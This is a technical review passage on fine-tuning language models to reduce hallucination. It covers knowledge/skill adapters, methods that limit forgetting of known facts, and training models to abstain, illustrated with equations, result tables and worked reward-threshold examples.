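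A more likely explanation is that most of the damage is in the knowledge adapters and disappears when they are removed. Suppose learning about Bergadena raises Greece's score for Milan from 2 to 5.01, just above Italy's 5. The model then places Milan in Greece until the trainer removes the adapter, which returns Greece's score to 2.

The skill adapter stays in the model, but training should store little of the new fact in it, because the knowledge adapter already holds that fact. If the knowledge adapter already gives "Greece" a probability of 0.95 for Bergadena, the gradient on the skill adapter is about a twentieth of what it would be for an entirely unfamiliar fact. The leakage results fit this account. The researchers also used separate knowledge adapters for real and invented PopQA subjects, so the invented facts could not interfere with the real ones during the second stage.

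However, the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted facts the model knew before fine-tuning but lost afterwards. Liu and colleagues compared total accuracy with that of a standard model, which may itself have lost facts, so their comparison could miss some forgetting. A direct test would be to put the Bergadena names into a knowledge adapter, train a skill adapter on top, remove the knowledge adapter, and ask the model about real cities.

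Interference is probably not the main reason for the 15.44% in the control either. The biography data covered only 397 people, while the largest losses in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment occurred with a million names. The control model was trained to write detailed biographies of people it had no information about, so learned guessing seems a better explanation.

### Limits of the evidence

More than half of the claims in Prereq-Tune's biographies are still false. The model trained on invented data still makes an average of 13.6 claims about each little-known person, and 77% of those claims are false. The multi-version data should teach the model to leave out facts outside its knowledge, but it only partly learns to do so.

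The two models' biographies of the actress Eliza Dushku illustrate both the improvement and the remaining errors. The standard model wrongly gave her a part in *Sons of Anarchy*. The Prereq-Tune model correctly named her role as Faith in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, but called her character in *True Lies* Jessica Angel instead of Dana.

The 2024 first draft by Liu and colleagues covered only Llama-3-8B, and the published version adds two larger models. On Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on biographies was 25.93% with standard SFT, 33.98% with familiar examples only and 39.24% with Prereq-Tune. On HotpotQA, the gains were about one point or less for both Qwen and Gemma 2 27B. The researchers did not test Gemma on biographies, so the large improvement there has been shown on only two base models, the larger with 14 billion parameters.

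The skill transfers well between the four tasks, though all of them ask for facts about named people, places or things. A model trained on invented biographies scored 74.83% on medical summaries, and one trained on invented medical subjects scored 44.08% on biographies. Both scores are within about a point of those from models trained for the task, but the transferred models made about one fewer claim per answer.

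General instruction data would be a much harder case. Many of its claims make sense only within a particular conversation or piece of code, so they are hard to turn into statements that a knowledge adapter can learn. The multi-version method would also need invented counterparts for them, such as a fictional programming library with consistent rules. Liu and colleagues did not try this or test whether their models got worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions.

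Two-stage training requires far more data preparation than standard SFT. At 6.5 sentences per person, five versions and 15 rewordings, the knowledge adapters need roughly 190,000 sentences about the 397 invented people, while standard SFT needs 397 Wikipedia extracts. The method then trains ten knowledge adapters and a skill adapter. The finished model carries only the skill adapter, so the extra work ends with training.

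### Later work on separating facts from skills

No other research group seems to have published a replication of these results. Becker and colleagues compare methods that change the training answers to fit the base model's knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues compare ways of restricting what fine-tuning changes. Neither comparison shows how Prereq-Tune performs against UNITcut, Recall Rewrite or self-distillation on the same model.

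Several later projects use related ideas. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reverse the order of training. They first train an adapter for the task, freeze it, and then train a separate knowledge adapter for each document. For each question, a search program picks the relevant documents. The model then answers with the task adapter and an average of those documents' adapters, so the facts stay available, unlike in Prereq-Tune.

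Earlier systems of this type had no separate task adapter, so each document adapter learned both the facts in the document and how to answer questions. Merging ten of them added the answering behaviour ten times over. To prevent this, Su and colleagues penalise overlap between the adapters by adding to the loss

$$\lambda \sum_\ell \left\| A_T^{(\ell)} A_K^{(\ell)\top} \right\|_F^2$$

where $A_T$ and $A_K$ are the $A$ matrices of the task and knowledge adapters in layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of each matrix are the input directions to which that adapter responds. The penalty is zero when every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other.

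The researchers tested models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, merging between one and ten documents. Performance with the older adapters often fell as the number of documents grew, while the separated adapters were usually steadier. The advantage varied between datasets, and putting the documents in the prompt remained competitive in some cases. These results support the idea that facts and skills can be stored in separate adapters, but they don't show whether the model makes up fewer answers when no document has the answer.

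*PALoRA* (2026) also starts with skills and keeps the new facts. Its first phase trains separate modules for mathematics, coding and science questions, and uses them to identify the parts of the weights those skills depend on. The second phase protects those parts while teaching the model trivia it could not answer before. Because the method is meant to add knowledge without losing skills, it would be a better fit than Prereq-Tune for a company that wants its model to learn a product catalogue.

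Invented data can also teach a model to combine facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions that a program had generated from rules, with no factual overlap with the test questions. Performance improved on every real-world benchmark tested, but the paper notes that some of the gain may come from learning the right answer format, and that training on real data from the same benchmark still worked better. Similarly, in Prereq-Tune's HotpotQA results, training on invented questions alone did not match training on real ones.

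*HypoTermInstruct*, by Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, instead leaves invented things unknown and trains the model to acknowledge its uncertainty. Its dataset contains 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions about terms that do not exist. The same answers can serve for many models, because researchers only need to check that a term is invented, not test what each base model knows. Prereq-Tune's main experiments did not train the model to acknowledge uncertainty, which may be why the model kept guessing about Mira Telka.

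## Limiting what fine-tuning can overwrite

Rewriting the training answers and teaching the facts first both require new data. Kaplan and colleagues instead keep the data unchanged and restrict how training can change the model, to keep it from losing facts it already knew.

Their baseline adapts the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in, and tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. Accuracy on these facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model memorised the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed level and ended at 96%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost a little less, ending at 85–86% with the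 Unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

### Training only the attention layers

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers seem to hold many of the stored facts. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) used this division to choose which weights to train in models that handle both images and text. Kaplan and colleagues applied the same idea to facts, training some weights and freezing the rest:

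| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, two input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward, all | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights (standard SFT) | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, Unknown facts removed | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

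Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer the questions, but it learned only about 80 of the 8,000 new facts and forgot very little. In the first five rows, forgetting increases with the number of new facts learned, whichever weights the researchers trained. Removing the Unknown facts still worked slightly better, but unlike freezing weights, it requires labelling them.

The attention layers in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment probably had room for the new facts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored over four times as many bits per weight as one of similar size on the attention layers. But even the attention adapter, with 406,000 weights, stored about 215,000 bits. Picking one answer out of a million takes 20 bits, so 8,000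 such facts would need only 160,000 bits. Kaplan and colleagues' attention layers have far more weights than that adapter, so they may have learned the facts too slowly at the settings used. With a longer run or a higher learning rate, they might learn the new facts, but the forgetting might also return.

In an appendix on the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report that training a single attention matrix prevented forgetting, but training all the attention weights did not. Their detailed figures contradict this, showing that training all the attention weights worked well. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) raises a more general problem: freezing a whole group of weights changes both where a model can learn and how many weights it can learn with, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

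The method is also in some tension with Dang and colleagues' finding that keeping the attention layers' output close to its starting point could recover lost answers. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' training examples were known facts, which may have kept the model attending to the names in the questions. Training attention alone would be riskier if every example of some question type were unfamiliar.

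### Self-distillation

Freezing is no use to a trainer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of this model, called the teacher.
3. Continue training on the full data, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's output probabilities on the same text.

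The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \text{KL}\left(q_j^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_j^{(\tau)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $M$ is the set of token positions, and $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the teacher's and the model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence, $\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. The temperature $\tau$ divides the models' scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens. The default settings are $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

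Since the teacher doesn't know the new facts, the penalty might seem to prevent the model from learning them. A simplified case shows why it need not. At a temperature of 1, the loss for a single token is lowest when

$$p = \frac{e + \lambda q}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $e$ gives the training answer a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Suppose the teacher, asked where Bergadena is, gives Italy 80% and Greece 5%, and the training answer is Greece. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise gives Greece 52.5% and Italy 40%, so the model answers "Greece", though with much less confidence than after standard SFT. With $\lambda = 1.5$, Greece gets 43% and Italy 48%, and the teacher's answer wins. In the experiments, a weight of 1.5 delayed the learning of new facts considerably, while weights of 0.1 and 0.5 allowed more forgetting.

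At the default settings, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, nearly as many as with standard SFT. Its final accuracy on the held-out known facts was 90.8%, about two points below the peak. The benefit was slightly larger for MaybeKnown facts, where final accuracy was about 58%, compared with 43% with standard SFT, but there was no benefit for WeaklyKnown facts.

The choice of teacher affects both how well the student learns and how much it forgets. When Kaplan and colleagues used the model as it was before any fine-tuning, the student learned the new facts much more slowly and did worst on the held-out ones, perhaps because the penalty also hindered it from learning the question format. Later snapshots protected less against forgetting because they had already begun to forget. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* when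 they taught recent news to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a penalty towards the original model. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave much the same result as standard SFT, and with weights of 0.3 or more the model answered far fewer questions about the news correctly.

Zhu and colleagues tested their model's knowledge of the news with questions outside the training set, while Kaplan and colleagues counted how many training answers theirs could reproduce. A trainer who needs a model to be able to use new facts should therefore test it with reworded questions.

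"Self-distillation" also refers to a rather different method. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a worked answer in the teacher's prompt, have the model write its own attempt without seeing that answer, and train the model towards the teacher's probabilities on that attempt. They report better results than SFT, including on facts about natural disasters in 2025. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, models trained this way answered only 6–10% of the news questions, compared with 36–48% after SFT. When a model has no idea of the answer, the teacher's probabilities on its attempts may provide little useful training signal.

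### Why penalties on the weights did less

Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with four methods that limit changes to the weights. The table gives each at its best setting.

| Method | Restriction | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | None | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | Pulls every weight towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | Pulls every weight towards a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
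| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Does so more strongly for weights that matter to old data | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | Trains only a small adapter | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | Keeps outputs close to the teacher's | 90.8% | 93.4% |

EWC was at a disadvantage because it needs the model's original training data to estimate which weights matter. Kaplan and colleagues did not have the pre-training data, so they used a sample of the known facts instead. With a much stronger penalty, EWC kept 86.9% of the held-out facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

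If forgetting comes from interference between similar names, weight changes of equal size can do very different amounts of harm. In the earlier example, one training step on Bergadena added 0.07 to Greece's score for Milan, while one on Loc_fcfb46ee added only 0.005. An L2 penalty treats the two steps alike, because it measures only how far the weights have moved.

A penalty on outputs directly measures the change in the model's scores. It cannot apply to Milan itself, which is not in the training data, but the data contains other known cities. An update that pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece is likely to push the answers for some of these cities in the same direction, so keeping their answers stable also helps to protect the answer for Milan.

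A further experiment supports this explanation, showing that the penalty only has to preserve the ranking of the plausible answers. When the researchers applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position (0.05% of the vocabulary), forgetting fell to about 3 points, as it did with the full penalty. When they chose the 76 tokens at random, forgetting stayed at about 10 points, no better than with standard SFT.

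How much a model's outputs change during fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across models, methods and datasets, which would account for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. A trainer should therefore test facts the model already knew rather than rely on KL divergence.

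### A test on ordinary instructions

Most fine-tuning data is not a list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, with the same self-distillation settings. They measured forgetting on 229 questions about facts that the base model knew well. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares the answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons won, with each tie counted as half a win. They took the AlpacaEval scores from the fourth of five epochs because standard SFT and self-distillation scored highest there.

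| Training | AlpacaEval, epoch 4 | Known facts, epoch 4 | Known facts, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Both methods ended with more known facts than standard SFT, but the differences are small. Self-distillation's final advantage is 13 questions out of 229, based on one training run per method. With 200 instructions, each AlpacaEval score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so the ranking of the three trained models could be due to chance.

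The size of the loss also depends on the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues report a drop of 7.4 points for standard SFT, measured from the model's peak of 86.9% in the third epoch. Measured from the base model, the drop is 2.6 points. Stopping after the third epoch would have avoided the loss, but a trainer who watched only AlpacaEval would have continued to the fourth, by which time accuracy on known facts had fallen to 80.3%.

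On this evidence, training only the attention layers suits a trainer who wants to change a model's style or format and doesn't need the facts in the data. It doesn't require a second model. Self-distillation suits a trainer who wants the facts too, but it requires the teacher's probabilities for every training example, which means running a second copy of the model or storing its outputs in advance. Neither method needed labels in the Alpaca test. A trainer who has already labelled the data and doesn't want the new facts can remove them, which gave the best result in the controlled experiment.

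### How much a small adapter can overwrite

Even a very small adapter can make a model lose facts it knew. Pletenev and colleagues applied an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, to the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model learned practically all of the new facts in sets of up to 500. After it was trained on 500 new facts, each paired with one known fact, 802 of the 2,732 facts that it had previously always recalled became Unknown.

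*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter of fixed rank can store only a limited amount of knowledge, and that a higher rank raises the limit. Reducing the rank until an adapter can no longer store the unfamiliar facts might therefore prevent some forgetting, but the experiments give little support for this. Kaplan and colleagues tried only ranks 16 and 64, and found slightly more forgetting at rank 16.

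Choosing which weights to update for each fact is more promising. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model of 1.3 billion parameters in which a table of a million memory slots replaced one feed-forward layer. Each token uses only a few slots. For each new fact, the researchers updated the 500 slots that the fact used heavily but ordinary pre-training text seldom used. After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, its score on a separate set of questions dropped by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for training all the weights. However, the model needs such a memory table from the start, and most models don't have one.

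### Protecting a skill while adding facts

New facts can also damage skills such as arithmetic. *PALoRA* protects a chosen skill by limiting the directions in which an adapter can change the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, each with its own strength. In the first phase, reinforcement learning on the skill adjusts only these strengths. The 64 components in each matrix whose strengths change the most are taken to be the ones the skill depends on. The second phase trains a LoRA adapter on the new facts with the loss

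$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_l} \left\| (B_l A_l)^\top u_{l,i} \right\|_2^2$$

where $B_l A_l$ is the adapter's change to matrix $l$, $\mathcal{I}_l$ is the set of protected components, and $u_{l,i}$ is the output direction of component $i$. The penalty is zero if the adapter writes nothing in those directions.

After training on 1,000 new facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.3% after training with ordinary LoRA. It recalled about the same share of the new facts in both cases (62.6% and 61.7%). The gain was 4.1 points on coding and under one point on science questions. Mistral 7B scored 5.3 points higher on mathematics than with ordinary LoRA, but two points lower on coding.

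Part of the mathematics gain may come from extra training. The finished model keeps the adjusted strengths from the first phase, which raised its score from 78.5% to 83.9% before it learned any facts. Ordinary LoRA had no such phase. However, a control with randomly chosen components scored only 72.6%, so choosing the right components seems to matter.

Protection also limits how well the model learns new facts. Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 increased recall of the new facts from 60.5% to 70.5% but reduced the mathematics score from 81.0% to 69.4%. The stated default penalty weight is 10, but the main mathematics result matches the run with a weight of 1, so anyone reproducing the results should check this setting.

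### Whether the model still guesses

None of these experiments shows that a model stops guessing about things it never knew. Kaplan and colleagues' results on held-out questions cover only facts the model had at least some knowledge of before fine-tuning, and *PALoRA* measures skills and recall of the new facts.

There is little evidence on guessing, but in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, training only a tiny adapter did not preserve the model's tendency to abstain. Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of 21,036 questions. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. With ten new facts it also answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times.

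Zhu and colleagues' method trains a model towards the predictions it makes when it can see the correct answer. After Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned the news this way, its TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6% to 36.5%, about as far as with standard SFT. This is another reason for caution, although TruthfulQA measures guessing only indirectly.

Training only the attention layers might even encourage guessing. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts, so nearly all the unfamiliar answers stayed unfamiliar throughout training. The easiest way to lower the loss on them was to make better blind guesses. Self-distillation lets the model memorise those answers, which should weaken the incentive to guess. But the teacher is a copy of the model trained for an epoch on questions that all have answers, and the penalty keeps the model close to that copy, which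 hasn't been trained to say "I don't know".

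## Training the model to say it does not know

A model may still guess even if a trainer removes every unfamiliar fact from its training answers. If every training question has an answer, the model gets no training in saying it doesn't know. Training therefore has to include abstention, either in the answers the model imitates or in the rewards it receives. The main risk is over-refusal, because a model can avoid wrong answers by refusing every question.

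### Relabelling unfamiliar questions

The simplest method is to change the answers in the training data while keeping the questions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) has the model answer each training question once and compares its reply with the reference answer. The main version keeps every reference answer and adds a question about whether the model is sure. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This still trains the model to state unfamiliar answers, so it learns to flag a guess but not to withhold it. A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the unfamiliar answers with phrases such as "It is not known".

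Gekhman and colleagues tested the replacement approach on PaLM 2-S by taking the training set that was half Unknown and changing the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the standard model answered all of them and got 43.0% right. After 50 epochs, the standard model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%, while the relabelled model's was still 61.8%, though it answered slightly fewer questions (55.6%).

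The 61.8% and the 43.0% have different denominators, so the gain looks larger than it is. The next table gives the results as percentages of all test questions. It also includes R-Tuning-R with LLaMA 7B on ParaRel, a set of short questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of.

| Test | Standard SFT, right | Standard SFT, wrong | Relabelled, right | Relabelled, wrong | Relabelled, abstained |
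|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, best stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| PaLM 2-S, 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, same domains as in training | 63.7 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 |
| LLaMA 7B, new domains | 43.4 | 56.6 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 71.9 |

At its best stopping point, PaLM 2-S avoided about five wrong answers for every right answer it lost. LLaMA 7B avoided about two for every right answer lost in new domains, and slightly more than one in the domains it was trained on.

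The labels probably explain much of that difference. LLaMA 7B answered 37.8% of the ParaRel test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 63.7% after standard SFT. If the training questions were similar, about a quarter of them were labeled "I don't know" even though the model would have answered them correctly after standard SFT. Some of the improvement may be better guessing, however. Gekhman and colleagues' SliCK test is less prone to this error because a fact counts as Unknown only after the model has failed 170 times, each time with example questions in the prompt.

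A single correct answer to a multiple-choice question can also overstate what the model knows, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. After training, LLaMA 7B answered 9.6% of the MMLU exam questions in the subjects it had trained on and got 46% of those right. In new subjects, it answered 13.0% and got 56% right.

The version of R-Tuning that keeps the answers loses no information, because users can decide how much confidence to require. Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision, which is high when the model's most confident answers are correct. On new ParaRel domains, R-Tuning raised LLaMA 13B's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered LLaMA 7B's from 78.1 to 74.6.

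They also tried labelling questions without reference answers. They had the model answer each question ten times, then labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This worked about as well as comparing answers with a reference, and better on ParaRel.

### Why relabelled models refuse too much

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), which introduces a method called CRaFT, attributes over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in relabelled data. Static conflicts occur when two similar questions have opposite labels, one with an answer and the other with "I don't know". Dynamic conflicts occur because the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay fixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Gradual Learning, one stage of fine-tuning made thousands of previously unreliable facts reliable and thousands of reliable ones unreliable. CRaFT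 selects training examples by how certain the model is as well as whether it is right, and filters out those where its knowledge is shifting.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, look instead at how each "I don't know" example affects other questions. The gradient of an example's loss gives the direction in which training on it moves the weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. GRAIT first keeps the unknown questions whose gradients best match the average for teaching refusal. It then gives each of them the weight

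$$w(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\langle g(x),\; \bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}}\rangle}{\tau}\right)$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient from training the model to answer question $x$ with "I don't know". The terms $\bar g_{\text{unknown}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{known}}$ are the average gradients for teaching that reply on unknown and on known questions, and $\tau$ is 0.05.

Suppose two examples both have an overlap of 0.30 with the unknown average, but the first has an overlap of 0.25 with the known average and the second has 0.20. The differences are 0.05 and 0.10, so the weights are in the ratio $e^1$ to $e^2$. The second example, which spreads less refusal to known questions, gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

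The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The rest are abstentions. One set of models was trained on MMLU and also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The other was trained on TriviaQA and also tested on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Method | MMLU, right / wrong | ARC-Challenge (new) | TriviaQA | NQ (new) |
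|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 56.6 / 28.3 | 25.1 / 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 57.8 / 27.7 | 27.0 / 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 | 70.2 / 8.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 21.9 / 38.8 |

GRAIT gives the fewest wrong answers in three of the four columns, and on NQ it comes within 0.2 points of the prompt. But it gives fewer right answers than R-Tuning in every column, so it does not reduce over-refusal in the ordinary sense. Instead, it avoids more wrong answers for each right answer it loses. The weighting helps only slightly, since the share of right answers was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower without it across the two models and four tests.

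Zhu, Jiang and colleagues suggest a reason over-refusal persists. On MMLU, the examples that did most to teach the model to refuse unknown questions also tended to do most to teach it to refuse known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. They conclude that such training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. GRAIT also computes its labels and weights once, before training, so it does not address stale labels.

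The choice of known examples mattered much more than the weighting. GRAIT keeps the questions the model answers most reliably. When the researchers chose known questions at random instead, right answers on MMLU rose from 50.4% to 61.4% and wrong ones from 6.9% to 20.5%. Training on questions the model only just knows seems to keep it answering near the limit of its knowledge, so a trainer can adjust how cautious the model becomes by changing the share of these questions in the data.

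### Invented facts with a chosen degree of familiarity

Many of these labelling errors come from testing what a model knows. Liu and colleagues avoid the test by deciding what the model knows. In their method, Prereq-Tune, the trainer can make an invented fact less familiar by training the knowledge adapter on fewer rewordings of it, or keep the fact unknown by leaving it out of that training.

The abstention training uses several versions of the same invented data, each with its own knowledge adapter. For each question, one adapter never saw the fact, and the training answer paired with it is "I don't know". The other adapters learned the fact, and their training answers state it. As with the biographies of Avery Linwood, the skill adapter has to respond to what the attached adapter holds. The labels are also less likely to become outdated, because the knowledge adapter stays frozen while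 the skill adapter trains.

Liu and colleagues compared this with relabelling real PopQA questions in the manner of R-Tuning:

| Result on PopQA | Relabelled real data | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered correctly | 53.20% | 54.94% |
| Known questions wrongly refused | 35.51% | 33.64% |
| Unknown questions refused | 85.32% | 85.63% |

As in the main PopQA comparison, the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Both models still refused about a third of the questions they were supposed to be able to answer. Prereq-Tune's practical advantage here is that the trainer doesn't have to find out which real facts the base model lacks.

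The same technique can teach a model to hedge. Liu and colleagues trained knowledge adapters on 15, 6 or 1 rewordings of each fact, with answers that began "I'm sure the answer is", "I think it might be" and "I don't know, my guess is", respectively. All the training subjects were invented, but when asked about real subjects, the model tended to sound sure about those with widely read Wikipedia pages and to express doubt about those with less-read pages. Page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows, so this result does not show how often "I'm sure" was justified.

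### The price of a guess

Reinforcement learning needs no "I don't know" labels, because the trainer only has to decide how much each kind of reply is worth. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

This is greater than zero only when $p$ is above 0.6, so answering pays only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right. In general, with rewards $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_w$ for a wrong one and $r_a$ for abstaining, answering pays when

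$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

Kang and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of −3 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold to zero. On a four-option question that the model knows nothing about, a blind guess has an expected reward of $5 \times 0.25 - 3 = -1.75$. This is better than the −3 this model gets for abstaining, but worse than the 0 the other model gets. As expected, when questions became less familiar, the model penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the other increasingly abstained.

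A trainer can also choose the threshold first and use the formula to calculate the penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a threshold of $t$ requires a reward of $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. For the model to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, the penalty has to be 9. The formula assumes the model has some usable signal of how likely it is to be right.

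### Judging long answers

A long answer usually contains both true and false claims, so it needs a more detailed score. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for each true claim in a biography or plot summary and −3 for each false one. Reinforcement learning requires scores for many answers, and checking every claim against documents was too slow, so they trained a reward model, a second language model that predicts the score.

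The reward model's scores are also less reliable when a subject is unfamiliar to it, and some of its errors are more harmful than others. If it scores an answer too low, the writing model may leave out something true, but scoring an invented claim as true means that reinforcement learning trains the writing model to invent more.

A reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Kang and colleagues trained a standard version on scored answers from GPT-3.5. Many of these contained true facts outside Llama 2 7B's knowledge, so a reward model built on Llama could learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores. For their conservative version, they used answers generated by Llama 2 7B itself. Most of what Llama generates about unfamiliar topics is false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

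| Training of the writing model | True claims, biographies | True claims, plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative version made at least as many true claims as the standard SFT model, so it did not gain accuracy just by saying less. On unfamiliar subjects it became vaguer, a kind of abstention that relabelling whole answers cannot teach. When asked about the television programme *Sam and Friends*, the standard model described a small yellow dog and its owner, while the conservative model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

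### The abstention trap

The threshold formula shows which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will produce that behavior. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that rewarding abstention can make a model stop attempting answers before it has learned to use what it knows.

They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. GRPO makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a group has six wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and two abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75, so training favours abstaining. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 would not weaken this effect, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. The average would be −0.975, and both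 the differences and the spread would be a tenth as large.

Early in training, groups of replies with only wrong answers and abstentions were much more common than groups that also included a correct answer. The model therefore learned to abstain before it had practised recalling facts. In one run with small batches, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question. All the replies in a group then had the same reward, so learning stopped.

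KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one reply in the group is correct, the question counts as solvable: a correct answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. The judgment is made afresh from each new group, so it follows the model as its knowledge changes. Training has two stages:

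1. Half of the questions use the KARL reward. The other half use a binary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a correct answer have no effect.
2. All questions use the KARL reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

This reward can favor guessing even when the model is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the model writes eight replies, seven of which attempt an answer, and each attempt has probability $p$ of being right. Abstaining in the eighth is rewarded only if all seven are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^7$. Answering is therefore the better choice when $p > (1-p)^7$, which means when $p$ is above about 20%. This threshold rises as more of the replies abstain, reaching 50% when only one other reply attempts an answer.

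The next table compares KARL with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the trained models used questions from NQ. RLKF applies preference training with labels fixed in advance. TruthRL, a 2025 method by Wei and colleagues, uses GRPO with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, which put the threshold for answering at 50%. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

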